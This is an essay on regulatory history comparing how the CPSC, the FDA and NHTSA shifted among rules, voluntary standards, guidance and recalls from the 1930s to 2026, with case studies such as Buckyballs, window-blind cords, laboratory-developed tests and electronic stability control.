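The court cases alone do not explain why the Commission stopped writing rules. Congress rewrote the Act in August 1981, well before the foam decision and 14 months after the lawn mower decision, which upheld all but one requirement of a demanding rule.

Under the amended Act, the Commission may not issue a standard if a voluntary one would adequately reduce the injuries and most firms are likely to follow it. For any rule it writes, it must publish a cost-benefit analysis, describe the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected them. It must also make findings about necessity, burden and cost, which a challenger can attack in court. Congress also repealed the section that let anyone petition for a standard and sue over a refusal.

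Voluntary standards come from private bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories and ASTM International, whose committees include trade groups, researchers and consumer advocates. Commission staff attend, recommend changes and offer technical help. The committees work by consensus and can also take years to finish a standard, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Commission has issued few rules since. The Congressional Research Service counted about 40 standards and bans between 1972 and 2018, most from before the 1981 amendments. Adler (2014), in *Questions for the Record*, counted only nine under the new requirements in 33 years, compared with hundreds of voluntary standards that the agency had helped write or improve. He told the Senate that the required findings took years and cost the agency millions of dollars, though he also attributed the decline in rules partly to the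 success of voluntary standards.

Adler wanted Congress to loosen these requirements, so his explanation calls for some caution. The agency had also shrunk from 978 employees in 1980 to fewer than 400 by 2007, and a staff that small would have struggled to write many rules under any procedure. White House review, which burdened NHTSA, probably did little to limit the CPSC's rulemaking. As an independent commission, the CPSC was not bound by the president's orders on costs and benefits, though Congress had written comparable requirements into the Act itself.

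Congress had ordered much of this shift, so it only partly counts as drift. The results were not obviously bad. Adler cited an estimate that the rate of deaths and injuries from consumer products fell 30 percent over three decades. Older rules, better medical care and voluntary standards could all have contributed, so the figure doesn't show whether more rules would have saved more people.

### Naming a product

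The Commission also has unusual difficulty warning the public. Section 6(b) of the Act requires it to take reasonable steps to make sure information about a firm's product is accurate and fair before releasing it. The firm generally gets a chance to object and can ask a court to block the release. Adler described this as close to a ban on timely disclosure of facts that nearly every other federal health and safety agency publishes routinely.

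This also weakens the agency in recall talks, because a firm has more time to bargain when the agency cannot quickly name its product. Agreeing on an announcement with the firm is often the fastest way to warn buyers, so the agency has a reason to settle even when it would prefer a stronger remedy.

In 2014 the Commission proposed to narrow section 6(b) so that it would no longer cover already public information, and so that staff could repeat earlier disclosures without notifying the firm again. Senator John Thune objected that a claim on a blog might then count as public information. Fairness to firms is a serious concern because a mistaken warning can ruin a small company. Congress had already given consumers a way around the restriction through a public database, opened in 2011, where they can report dangerous products.

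### How a recall is negotiated

The Act requires a firm to tell the Commission immediately if it has information suggesting that its product is a substantial hazard. Staff then investigate, make a preliminary finding, and grade the hazard A, B or C. Grade A means that death or grievous injury is likely, or that serious injury is very likely. Staff then work out a plan with the firm, which may include stopping sales, notifying buyers, and offering a repair, replacement or refund.

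Under the Fast Track program, a firm that is ready to act can skip the preliminary finding and start its recall almost at once. The Commission created the program to get dangerous products out of shops and homes sooner. Firms also benefit because they avoid an official conclusion that the product is hazardous, which injured customers could use in a lawsuit.

A "voluntary" recall that the agency negotiates with a manufacturer also binds shops that never signed the agreement, because a 2008 law made it illegal to sell a recalled product. The law also raised the maximum civil penalty from $1.825 million to $15 million. If the agency wins a forced recall, the Commission now chooses between repair, replacement and refund, a choice the firm used to make, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*.

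The Commission rarely has to use the formal route, but it did in 2012 over Buckyballs, small and powerful magnets sold as a desk toy. When a child swallows two or more, the magnets attract each other through the walls of the intestine and can tear holes in it. Staff knew of more than two dozen cases of people swallowing such magnets, at least a dozen of which involved Buckyballs. The company, Maxfield and Oberton, refused a recall, and the Commission filed a complaint against it in July.

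The Act allowed the agency to ask a court to halt sales during the case, but staff instead asked retailers to stop selling the magnets. Thune said this all but guaranteed the company's bankruptcy, while Adler replied that the Act allows the agency to seek help from retailers as well as manufacturers. After the company dissolved, staff added one of its principals, Craig Zucker, to the case as an individual. He eventually settled, and the commissioners never ruled on whether he could be personally liable. The request to retailers was the most effective step, and it left the company no order to appeal.

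### Standards that Congress ordered

In 2007 firms recalled millions of products, many of them toys from China. The recalls alarmed the public and made Congress question a system that mostly acted after products had reached homes. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate.

Section 104 of the new law told the Commission to issue binding standards for durable infant and toddler products such as cribs, walkers and bath seats. Each had to be "substantially the same as" the existing voluntary standard, or stricter if that would reduce the risk further, as CPSC (2011) explained in issuing one of them. Congress set short deadlines and let the Commission use ordinary notice and comment, without the 1981 findings, though it still had to consider the effect on small businesses. The law also requires an independent laboratory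 to test children's products before they go on sale.

Adler counted at least 10 rules in the first four years that would otherwise have had to go through the old procedure. By 2025 the Commission had issued 28 rules for infant and toddler products under section 104, according to CPSC's *Third Party Testing of Children's Products*. Adler counted nine ordinary rules over a period about twice as long.

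Besides a lighter procedure, the Commission now had deadlines and more money, and it could start from a text that industry had already accepted. By 2012 its budget had grown from $62 million to just over $100 million and its staff to more than 500. The new rules usually made firms do what the better ones were already doing. That matters for safety, because voluntary standards do not bind careless firms or unfamiliar importers. But it is a more modest job than forcing a new technology, and most of these rules were less ambitious than the mower standard.

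The same pattern appeared after Congress passed Reese's Law, which covers the small round batteries that children swallow. The Commission proposed a rule in February 2023, Underwriters Laboratories then updated its voluntary standard, and in September the Commission made the updated version binding. This sequence suggests that voluntary standards improve when the agency has a credible rule ready to replace them, and that the two tools compete less than Congress assumed in the 1981 amendments.

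Congress could also replace a rule the agency had written. In November 2022 the Commission published its own standard to stop dressers from tipping onto children. The next month a law known as STURDY required the Commission to issue a standard that met certain tests or adopt a voluntary standard that did. In April 2023 the Commission decided that an ASTM standard qualified and adopted it in place of its own.

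Rules issued under the ordinary procedure fared worse in court. In 2014 the Commission limited the size and strength of the magnets sold in sets like Buckyballs. Zen Magnets, the only remaining importer and distributor that the rule targeted, sued. The Tenth Circuit vacated the rule in 2016 because the required findings were incomplete and poorly explained (Justia, *Zen Magnets v. Consumer Product Safety Comm'n*, 2016). The court allowed the Commission to estimate injuries from emergency room reports, but found that it had not given enough reason to trust the estimates.

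*Zen Magnets Wins a Very Rare Victory*, an article in Reason, reported Zen Magnets' claim that no court had vacated a CPSC rule in about 33 years, which would make the foam case the last such loss. The Commission had issued so few rules to challenge that this gap is weaker evidence of friendly courts than it seems. It published a new magnet standard in September 2022, almost six years after a court vacated the old one.

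The Commission lost in court again, this time over window blinds. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) was meant to keep children aged eight and under from strangling on the cords, and it effectively banned corded products. The manufacturers' association sued within two days. The D.C. Circuit vacated the rule in September 2023, according to Justia's *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC* (2023).

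One reason was that the Commission had not disclosed some of the injury data it relied on. The judges rejected other industry arguments, including a claim that the agency had ignored changes to the voluntary standard (Public Citizen, *DC Circuit Vacates CPSC Rule on Window Covering Cords*). The commissioners had earlier refused a request for 75 more days of comment. They had gone ahead against their own lawyers' advice, according to FDA Law Blog's *CPSC Decision Highlights Some Don’ts of Agency Rulemaking*.

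Forty-five years after the pool slide case, the Commission had again relied on evidence that critics could not check. The findings required by the 1981 amendments did not cause that mistake. Every agency must give the public a fair chance to comment on its evidence, and the same failure could have invalidated a rule issued under the lighter procedure of 2008. The magnet case is better evidence against the 1981 amendments, because the judges in that case faulted the findings themselves.

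### Withdrawals and a record year

The longest test of the ordinary procedure was over table saws. The Commission received a petition about them in 2003. In October 2011 it unanimously published an advance notice, the step before a formal proposal. Adler told Congress the next year that the saws were sending almost 40,000 people a year to emergency departments, with 4,000 amputations. By May 2017 the Commission had a proposed standard, according to CPSC. On August 20, 2025, it announced that it was dropping the rule.

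The file had been open for about 22 years. If amputations had stayed at the rate Adler gave, there would have been about 88,000 in that time. A rule would have prevented only some of them, because it would have covered new saws but not those already in workshops.

The announcement, CPSC (2025), also covered five other unfinished rules. They included a rule on recreational off-highway vehicles, in progress since 2009, and the 2014 proposal on section 6(b). Acting Chairman Peter Feldman said the agency would not spend limited resources on rules that reduced consumer choice or gave foreign competitors an unfair advantage. The agency added that some proposals had been on its agenda for years without final action, and that Congress had told it not to finish certain rules.

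These withdrawals came from new leadership following President Trump's priorities, not from court orders. The slow procedure had made them easy, because the longer a rule takes, the more elections it goes through before it is finished. The *State Farm* ruling protects finished rules, but the table-saw rule was still a proposal after 22 years and several changes of president.

The Commission also withdrew its guidance on the dollar value of preventing a death, arguing that the figure inflated the benefits of rules and put the rules at legal risk. A later Commission that uses a lower value will find it harder to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs.

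Recalls and product warnings, by contrast, rose 32 percent over the year to a record 542, according to CPSC's list of its achievements under Trump. The total combines recalls that firms agreed to with warnings that the agency issued itself, so it does not show how many products firms repaired, replaced or refunded. The agency had also sent more staff to the ports and widened its investigations of Chinese online sellers. It would hardly have advertised this record if it simply wanted to go easy on business. The administration objected to binding requirements for whole industries but was content to pursue individual products, especially imported ones.

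The Commission did much of this without a quorum. In May 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members without giving a cause. Feldman and the other remaining commissioner, Douglas Dziak, voted to give the chairman almost all of the Commission's authority, and Dziak resigned that August. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026) noted in April that no court had yet decided whether the transfer was legal. That doubt gives a lone commissioner another reason to prefer recalls, because anyone challenging a new rule could also argue that he had no power to issue it, while a firm that has agreed to a recall has little reason to object.

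The administration has also proposed moving the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would take an act of Congress. Its 2026 budget request would fund 459 employees, down from about 545 in 2024.

Karen Sessions joined the Commission on August 19, 2026, and Brien Lorenze on September 8, which restored the quorum, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Feldman welcomed them and promised to build on the agency's enforcement results. If the new majority or a later one wanted a table-saw rule, it would probably have to start again with a new proposal, and the 1981 requirements would still apply.

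## Drugs and medical devices, 1938 to 2026: guidance in place of rules

The FDA can keep a new drug off the market until the maker shows that it is safe and effective. NHTSA and the CPSC have no comparable power over the products they regulate. The FDA has reviewed new drugs continuously since 1938, while its other methods have shifted from court cases to rules and then to guidance. Much the same judges, presidents and Congresses oversaw both drug review, which lasted, and rulemaking, which faded, so the FDA's record helps to separate the causes of drift.

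### From court cases to rules

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, let the government act only after a bad product had gone on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The act required makers of new drugs to send the FDA evidence of safety, and let them start selling if the agency raised no objection within a set time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required firms to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

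On most other matters the FDA went to court, where it could ask a judge to seize goods, stop a firm's conduct or punish its managers. According to *Is Rulemaking Old Medicine at the FDA?* (1997), a Harvard law student's paper, the agency did this until about 1970, then turned to rules because the problems had become too numerous and complex to handle case by case.

The 1938 Act already allowed binding rules on certain subjects, including the composition of foods. But anyone affected could demand a hearing much like a trial, a procedure lawyers call formal rulemaking. In 1959 the FDA proposed that anything sold as peanut butter should be at least 95 percent peanuts. Makers who added other oils objected. The FDA lowered the minimum to 90 percent, the makers insisted on 87, and the hearing transcript ran to 7,736 pages. The companies then sued over the final order, in what Open Casebook calls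 the "Peanut Butter Wars", and a federal appeals court upheld the FDA in 1970. The law professor Robert Hamilton wrote in 1972 that the agency's two major formal proceedings had each taken, or would take, more than ten years from proposal to effect (Noah 2008, *The Little Agency That Could*).

The FDA gave up formal rulemaking because even a win took a decade. Hostile judges cannot be the explanation, since the agency won the peanut butter case. Courts then accepted that a general clause in the Act let the FDA issue binding rules through ordinary notice and comment. A 1977 rule on the sale of hearing aids took less than a year from proposal to final text. Rules also made enforcement easier, because the FDA had only to show that a firm had broken one, instead of proving that the firm's conduct violated the Act itself.

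### Why the rules slowed down

Judges made rules harder to write. In 1967, in a case about drug labels, the Supreme Court let manufacturers challenge an FDA rule before the agency had enforced it. Ten years later another federal court threw out a rule on cooking whitefish because the FDA had relied on studies that it had not mentioned in its proposal. The CPSC lost its window-blind rule through the same kind of mistake. Still, Noah describes the FDA's record in court as enviable, because judges trusted its scientific expertise. If courts were the main cause of drift, the FDA should have kept writing rules longer than NHTSA and the CPSC, which did not have that advantage.

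Much of the delay came from inside the government. *Is Rulemaking Old Medicine at the FDA?* cites Tom Scarlet, the FDA's chief counsel from 1981 to 1989, as saying that the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, insisted on reading every rule before OMB saw it. The department read each one twice, as a proposal and as a final text, which often added two or three years. Counting OMB review, comments and lawsuits as well, Scarlet estimated that the changes of the 1970s and 1980s added at least five years to a rule. He also said that rules moved quickly when outside political pressure was behind them.

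Officials have an interest in blaming their overseers, and the paper rests on a handful of interviews, but other evidence points the same way. In 1992 Congress's auditors found that 72 percent of 301 proposed FDA regulations had been pending for more than five years. The auditors thought better management could have overcome the delays. Thomas Hwang and colleagues found that the FDA took 7.3 years on average to finish medical product rules that took effect between 2000 and 2012, as Cardiovascular Business' *FDA rulemaking process lacks transparency, efficiency* reported. Rules with a cost-benefit analysis took longest, and long reviews often ended in a weaker rule than the FDA had proposed. The analysis may not have weakened them, since a rule that provokes strong opposition is likely to be both slow and diluted. Some FDA staff valued the analysis because it exposed provisions that would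 not have worked.

The hearing aid rule shows the difference between rulemaking and guidance. It required a doctor's statement before a sale but let the buyer waive it. FDA investigators later found that 80 to 90 percent of buyers did so, often because sellers had misled them. In the 1990s the agency announced that it might abolish the waiver and received more than 3,000 comments. Three years later it had still not published a proposal, and it never finished the change. In December 2016 it relaxed the rule instead, announcing in guidance that took effect immediately that it would no longer enforce the requirement for adults.

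### Counting rules and guidance

The legal scholar Todd Rakoff suggested in 2000 that agencies were turning to guidance, possibly in preference to rules, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. In *Perception and Process at the Food and Drug Administration*, Seiguer and Smith (2005) counted what the FDA published from January 2001 to mid-November 2003. They left out routine notices and technical corrections, and counted guidance only if it set out new or significantly changed policy. They also interviewed eight FDA officials and twelve industry representatives.

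| Part of the FDA | Rules | Guidance documents | Guidance per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27 | 100 | 3.7 |
| Biologics (such as vaccines and blood products) | 7 | 47 | 6.7 |
| Veterinary medicine | 8 | 37 | 4.6 |
| Medical devices | 48 | 71 | 1.5 |
| Food | 26 | 32 | 1.2 |
| Commissioner's office | 13 | 11 | 0.8 |
| **Whole agency** | **129** | **298** | **2.3** |

Both columns include proposals and drafts as well as final texts, so a single policy can appear twice. Seiguer and Smith covered only three years and did not compare them with an earlier period, so their finding that guidance outnumbered rules cannot show a shift. The FDA may always have worked that way. By the mid-1990s the FDA had well over a thousand guidance documents, according to Noah's later article *Governance by the Backdoor* (2014). The total, including drafts, had passed 2,000 by 2017, according to Washington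 Legal Foundation's *WLF Calls on FDA to Reduce Reliance on Guidance Documents* (2017), a statement by a free-market group that wanted the agency to issue fewer. This growth does not show that the FDA was issuing more guidance each year, because old documents accumulate even if yearly output stays flat.

The FDA centers that approve products before sale, for drugs, biologics and animal medicines, issued between 3.7 and 6.7 guidance documents for each rule. The food center, which mostly acts after sale, wrote almost as many rules as guidance documents. One interviewee with long experience of the agency explained that a center that enforces through approval can rely on guidance, while a center that must take firms to court needs rules that a court will enforce. The device center's ratio fell in between, partly because the FDA used rules to assign types of device to risk classes.

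### Good guidance practices

Firms complained in the 1990s that FDA staff treated guidance as binding. The agency responded in 1997 with its good guidance practices policy. Later that year, Congress wrote parts of the policy into law and told the agency to issue the rest as a regulation, which it did (FDA, 2000). The FDA normally publishes a draft for comment before issuing final guidance that sets a new interpretation, makes more than a minor change in policy or deals with complex or controversial science. It does not have to answer each comment. Each guidance document must include a statement that it is not binding, and a firm may use another approach that satisfies the law. FDA employees may depart from guidance only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement.

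The Administrative Procedure Act does not require any of this of other agencies. Stacy Cline Amin, then the FDA's chief counsel, defended the system in *FDA Chief Counsel's Remarks to the 2019 FDLI Policy Conference* (2019). She argued that firms learn from guidance in advance how the agency reads the law, and noted that Congress often orders the FDA to issue it. Congress therefore approved of the FDA's reliance on guidance after 1997, as it did of the CPSC's reliance on voluntary standards after 1981, and only the earlier part of the FDA's shift is clearly drift.

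One official told Seiguer and Smith that the new procedure had "almost elevated guidancemaking to rulemaking level", and others said that guidance could now take as long as a rule. Some documents stayed in draft for years, while firms followed them as if they were final. The White House mostly left guidance alone. President George W. Bush put significant guidance under OMB review in 2007, but President Obama revoked the order in 2009. The Mercatus Center's *Where Is the OIRA Oversight of FDA Guidance Documents?* found little sign in public records that OMB was reviewing the FDA's documents. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (2024), an advocacy paper, recounts how the health department adopted its own limits on guidance in 2020 and repealed them in 2022.

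### Why firms obey

*Procedural Safeguards for Agency Guidance* (Mantel, 2009) explains why most firms follow guidance that they could lawfully ignore. By the time a court will hear a challenge, the firm may already have lost an approval or a license. Judges also tended to defer to the agency in the cases they did hear. A lawsuit can spoil a relationship that the firm will need for years, so a firm that can comply easily has little reason to sue.

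These pressures are unusually strong at the FDA because the agency that writes the guidance also decides on a firm's next application and inspects its factories. Many firms also welcome clear instructions that bind their competitors in practice. An industry representative told Seiguer and Smith that most business people "don't know the difference between a reg and a guidance".

Noah calls the FDA's use of threats to win compliance "arm-twisting" and objects that it lets the agency obtain things Congress never authorized it to demand. An FDA warning letter gives a firm a short time to fix the problems it lists. In letters about drugs and devices, the agency used to add that it had told government purchasers to stop dealing with the firm. Few companies could afford to lose those sales, since the federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs. When firms sued, the FDA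 argued that the dispute was not ready for a court to decide, and only one court ever accepted a case because of a purchasing freeze.

It is hard to tell how often the FDA abuses this position. Noah cites a 1993 Forbes report in which 84 percent of survey respondents had dropped a possibly valid complaint against the agency for fear of retaliation. But when a House committee aired five such stories in 1995, Representative John Dingell replied that a fuller review made the charges look "decidedly premature". Fear of retaliation is enough to make firms comply, whether or not the agency would retaliate. Courts occasionally step in. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA had in effect made binding rules without notice and comment when it set limits for a contaminant in food.

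The legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and advocacy groups for a 2019 study of how far guidance binds in practice. He found that firms feel the strongest pressure to follow guidance when they need an agency's approval in advance or deal with it repeatedly. He also found that officials seldom set out to coerce anyone, but they resist exceptions because other firms would complain of unequal treatment and because they lack the time to judge each alternative. Such officials could follow the good guidance practices fully and still leave firms with little choice.

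Raso (2010), in *Strategic or Sincere?*, challenged the assumption that agencies use guidance to dodge rulemaking. He examined the documents that agencies had listed as significant under Bush's order, and tested whether they issued more of them when a rule would have met more resistance, for example when Congress and the president disagreed. They generally did not, and significant guidance was fairly rare. This is good evidence against the view that officials deliberately use guidance to avoid oversight. It is weaker evidence against drift, because the agencies themselves decided what counted as significant, and an agency that has preferred guidance for decades might show little change from one Congress to the next. Raso also notes that guidance works best for agencies that act as gatekeepers, for example to makers of medical devices.

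### Why premarket approval lasted

Patients have protested that the FDA's approval reviews took too long, and drug companies have lobbied against the reviews for decades. But unlike a carmaker fighting a safety standard, a drug company loses sales while it argues, so its best course is usually to send better data.

After 1962 the FDA had to apply its new effectiveness test to drugs that it had cleared for safety alone since 1938. These drugs were already on sale, so delay now helped their makers, and each maker could ask for a hearing before losing its approval. In 1970 the FDA issued a rule that defined a proper study, and it refused a hearing to any company without one. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1973. Of roughly 3,400 products, the agency eventually judged more than 1,000 ineffective. It could do so because the law required makers to prove that their drugs worked, even drugs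 already on sale.

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, in return for target dates for decisions, and device makers have done the same since 2002. Sun and Ferguson (2016), in *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act*, explain that quicker reviews bring useful devices to patients sooner but may let more unsafe ones through. The arrangement also gives industry a say in its terms, which Congress has periodically left the agency and the companies to work out. Political pressure has made approval faster and in some ways easier, but Congress has never abolished the approval requirement, which helps explain why some proposals for overseeing AI models would copy it.

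### The lighter route for devices

Congress extended premarket review to medical devices in 1976 and divided them into three classes. Tongue depressors are in Class I, and artificial hearts are in Class III, which requires approval much like a drug's. A new device goes into Class III automatically unless its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the law passed, according to the Heritage Foundation's *FDA Reform*. The maker claims equivalence in a filing called a 510(k), which usually requires no clinical trial.

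Most devices that need any review now go through the 510(k) process. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that a premarket approval review took the FDA about 1,200 hours and a 510(k) review about 20. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) filings and gave premarket approval to 32.

The exceptions that Congress made for old products lasted longest. Makers of high-risk device types already on sale in 1976, and of later equivalents, could use the 510(k) route until the FDA issued a regulation requiring full approval for that type, so they gained from every year the agency delayed. These regulations stalled as other rules had, and in 2009 Congress's auditors reported that the agency was still clearing some high-risk types through 510(k). In 2012 Congress let the agency require approval by a simpler order instead of a rule. In 2016 the agency used such an order for metal-on-metal hip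 implants, which had by then injured many patients.

### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is a medical test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, such as a hospital's own genetic screen. The FDA long maintained that these tests were devices under the 1976 law but, with few exceptions, chose not to enforce the law against the laboratories. At first, most of the tests were simple, and hospitals used them on their own patients. Later, commercial laboratories sold complex ones nationwide, and a wrong result could lead to the wrong cancer treatment.

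The agency tried guidance first. Congress had required it in 2012 to give 60 days' notice before issuing any guidance on these tests, and in October 2014 the FDA published a draft that would have phased in review, starting with the riskiest tests. Laboratories questioned whether the FDA had the power to make such a large change and argued that it would at least need a rule. Soon after the 2016 election, the FDA said it would not finish the draft. In 2020 the health department announced that the agency could not require review of these tests without notice-and-comment rulemaking, but a new administration withdrew that policy in 2021. A bill to create a separate system for diagnostic tests failed in Congress in 2022.

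The FDA then took the more contested path, proposing a rule in October 2023 and issuing the final version in May 2024. The rule added ten words to the regulation, stating that test products are devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The preamble set out a four-year schedule for ending the agency's tolerance. A laboratory trade association sued within weeks, and a society of molecular pathologists later sued too.

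On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas struck down the FDA's entire rule treating laboratory tests as medical devices. He held that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory's test is a professional service, which Congress had regulated under a separate law. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of its statute, so he gave little weight to the FDA's decades-old position that such tests were devices. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the agency deleted the ten words the rule had added to its regulations.

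The FDA had followed the procedure that critics of guidance recommend, and it ended up worse off than if it had done nothing. While the agency only claimed the power, laboratories had little to challenge in court, and some took the claim seriously. The rule gave them a final decision to challenge, and the challenge defeated the claim. Better evidence would not have saved the rule, because the judge objected to the agency's authority. The new administration also contributed by choosing not to appeal. An official who watched the episode would probably conclude that guidance is the safest way to assert an uncertain legal power.

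### AI-enabled devices

AI software that diagnoses or helps treat disease can be a medical device, in which case the FDA regulates it through the same classes and filings as other devices. In 2018 the agency authorized a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, as Amin noted the following year. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, the great majority of them cleared through 510(k) filings.

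A significant change to a device normally requires a new filing, a requirement that was not designed for software whose makers keep retraining it. The FDA suggested a solution in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into the Act in December 2022. A maker can now include a change control plan in its application, listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new filing. The agency finished guidance on what a good plan contains in December 2024, and a month later it published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices from design to retirement.

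The plan binds the maker because it is part of the product's authorization. The guidance has force only because a reviewer will read the application with it in mind. The core of the system is therefore legally binding, although the FDA has written hardly any rules for AI.

Software outside the review has no such core. The FDA uses guidance to say which programs that advise doctors it will leave alone, and in January 2026 it enlarged that group. Among other changes, it said it would not enforce device requirements against some programs that give a doctor a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Patients who think this is too lenient have as little recourse in court as car owners who object to a weak recall.

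### When guidance dried up

Guidance then became harder to issue too. The FDA's device center published between 38 and 48 draft or final guidance documents a year in the last three years of the Biden administration. In 2025 it had published 15 by October 21, according to *Where Have All the Good Guidance Gone?* (Gonzalez, 2025), an article on a law firm's blog. President Trump had frozen new rules and guidance until his own appointees could review them, and an order of January 31, 2025, required agencies to rescind ten existing rules or guidance documents for each new one. The FDA had also lost many of the specialists who write guidance. Its plans for 2026 listed up to 21 documents, down from 29 the year before.

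The order removed one of the main attractions of guidance by putting it under the same presidential limit as rules. The FDA did not return to rules in response. Inspections of device firms and warning letters continued at about their earlier pace, and Gonzalez noticed more letters about low-risk consumer devices. He advised companies to ask the agency about their own products before applying, because they might otherwise learn its views during an inspection. He allowed that the drop might be noise. If it lasts, large firms that talk to the FDA regularly will cope better than newcomers, because the agency gives such advice privately, and competitors and patients do not see it.

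## Cars, 1987 to 2017: rules that followed industry, and a dispute over the evidence

NHTSA issued very few significant safety rules between 1987 and 2002, which Mashaw and Harfst call the "Ice Age" of its rulemaking. It then issued eight major rules in about a decade, most of which required equipment that carmakers were already installing or had promised to install. Scholars disagree about whether this record amounts to a retreat from rules and how much the courts contributed to it. Both sides rely partly on the same two 2004 NHTSA studies of what its standards cost and how many lives they saved.

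### Fifteen quiet years

In the cost study, NHTSA could identify only fourteen standards that had measurably changed the price or weight of a passenger car. About 98 percent of the cost that standards added to 2001 models came from those already in force in 1974 and from later upgrades to two of them, one covering belts and airbags and the other side impacts. The agency still published rules in these years, but few had a measurable effect.

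President Reagan's appointees caused much of the slowdown. His first NHTSA administrator, Raymond Peck, had been a coal industry lobbyist, and his second, Diane Steed, had reviewed regulations at OMB. NHTSA staff told Marissa Golden, who interviewed them for a book published in 2000, that both administrators usually sent proposals back for more research instead of rejecting them outright. One engineer recalled that a proposed rule on child-resistant hooks for rear seats would have cost about a dollar a car, and that Peck kept returning it and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents. NHTSA also lost nearly a third of its professional staff, including many of the engineers who wrote rules, and its budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988.

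Congress did not make up for this. Representative John Dingell, whose district included Ford's headquarters, chaired the House committee that oversaw NHTSA from 1981 to 1995. In the 1980s the Senate approved three bills ordering the agency to act on particular hazards, and all three died in the House.

The courts played a smaller part because carmakers had little to sue over and judges rarely review an agency that does nothing. But Golden found that staff still remembered the court defeats of the 1970s and wanted above all to avoid more. That made them unlikely to challenge superiors who preferred delay. Those defeats probably still mattered a decade later, though mostly by weakening resistance to a president who would have cut back rules anyway.

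### Orders from Congress

Between 1991 and 2012 Congress passed eight statutes requiring NHTSA to address particular safety problems, usually by a deadline. Three were broad. A 1991 law covered eight subjects, including airbags, antilock brakes and rollovers. A 2000 law, which followed hearings on defective Firestone tires, dealt mainly with tires, and a 2005 law mainly with rollovers and side impacts. The other five mostly protected particular groups, such as small children and pedestrians with poor sight.

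These laws got NHTSA writing rules again, but ambitious rules remained hard to defend. A standard still had to be practicable and objective, and firms could still challenge it before anyone had built a car to meet it. The deadlines gave the agency less time to collect the evidence that judges wanted, so NHTSA opposed many of the provisions, warning that hurried rules would end in lawsuits. On several subjects the law only required NHTSA to consider a rule, which allowed it in 1994 to drop work on a rollover standard it had first announced in 1973.

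Congress also asked for little that was new. When it ordered airbags in 1991, carmakers already planned to put them on both sides of the front seat in 90 percent of passenger vehicles by the 1995 model year. Europe and Japan already required antilock brakes on heavy trucks. In 2005 Congress set a 2008 deadline for a stronger roof standard that NHTSA had planned to finish in 2006.

Airbags then gave Congress a reason for more caution. They inflate with great force, and by 1997 NHTSA had linked them to 52 deaths, including those of 32 infants and children. Carmakers blamed the force that the standard required. NHTSA replied that the industry had known of the danger for decades and that the standard allowed airbag designs that were safer for small people. Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee, warned against forcing a new technology on the public before anyone fully understood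 the consequences. In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to require better airbags, but few members still supported technology forcing.

Congress was ordering rules in the same period, but the tool it greatly strengthened was the recall. Laws passed in 2000, 2012 and 2015 raised the maximum fine for recall violations to $15 million, then $35 million, then $105 million. Manufacturers also had to start sending NHTSA regular reports on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims.

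### Eight major rules

OMB counted eight major safety rules from NHTSA between October 2002 and September 2011, and none in the next two years. By the agency's own estimates, the eight rules cost between $3.7 billion and $7.3 billion a year and brought benefits of $11.2 billion to $19.1 billion. NHTSA issued seven of them in direct response to orders from Congress. The estimates are probably much too high, because NHTSA does not try to predict what carmakers would have gone on to do without a rule.

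More than half of the benefits came from a rule on electronic stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels when a driver starts to lose control of the car. NHTSA proposed the rule in September 2006 and finished it just seven months later. It estimated that putting the system in every light vehicle would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year, at an average cost of $58 a vehicle. But carmakers had already fitted it to 29 percent of their 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011, and 98 percent of the existing systems met the standard. NHTSA therefore credited the rule only with the increase from 71 to 100 percent, which it estimated would save 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year.

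Even that figure depends on the assumption that carmakers would have stopped at 71 percent. Ford had already announced that it would go to 100 percent, and Mashaw and Harfst, extending the trend, estimate that the whole industry would have done so between 2012 and 2015. The rule required the system in nearly all light vehicles by the 2012 model year, so if they are right, it sped up adoption by three years at most. That could still have saved a fair number of lives, since safety equipment usually reaches the cheapest models last and cars stay on the road for years.

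After the Ninth Circuit ruled against NHTSA's original truck brake standard in 1978, American manufacturers stopped developing antilock brakes for heavy vehicles. One supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. Manufacturers elsewhere continued, and by 1991 Europe and Australia had about 2.4 million units in use. Congress ordered NHTSA to take up truck brakes again, and in 1995 the agency followed Europe by in effect requiring antilock brakes. In 2009 it cut the permitted stopping distance for most large trucks by 30 percent, to roughly the distance it had proposed in 1971. This history is the best evidence that a court ruling held back a technology, although the American devices of the 1970s had failed so often that truckers might have abandoned them anyway.

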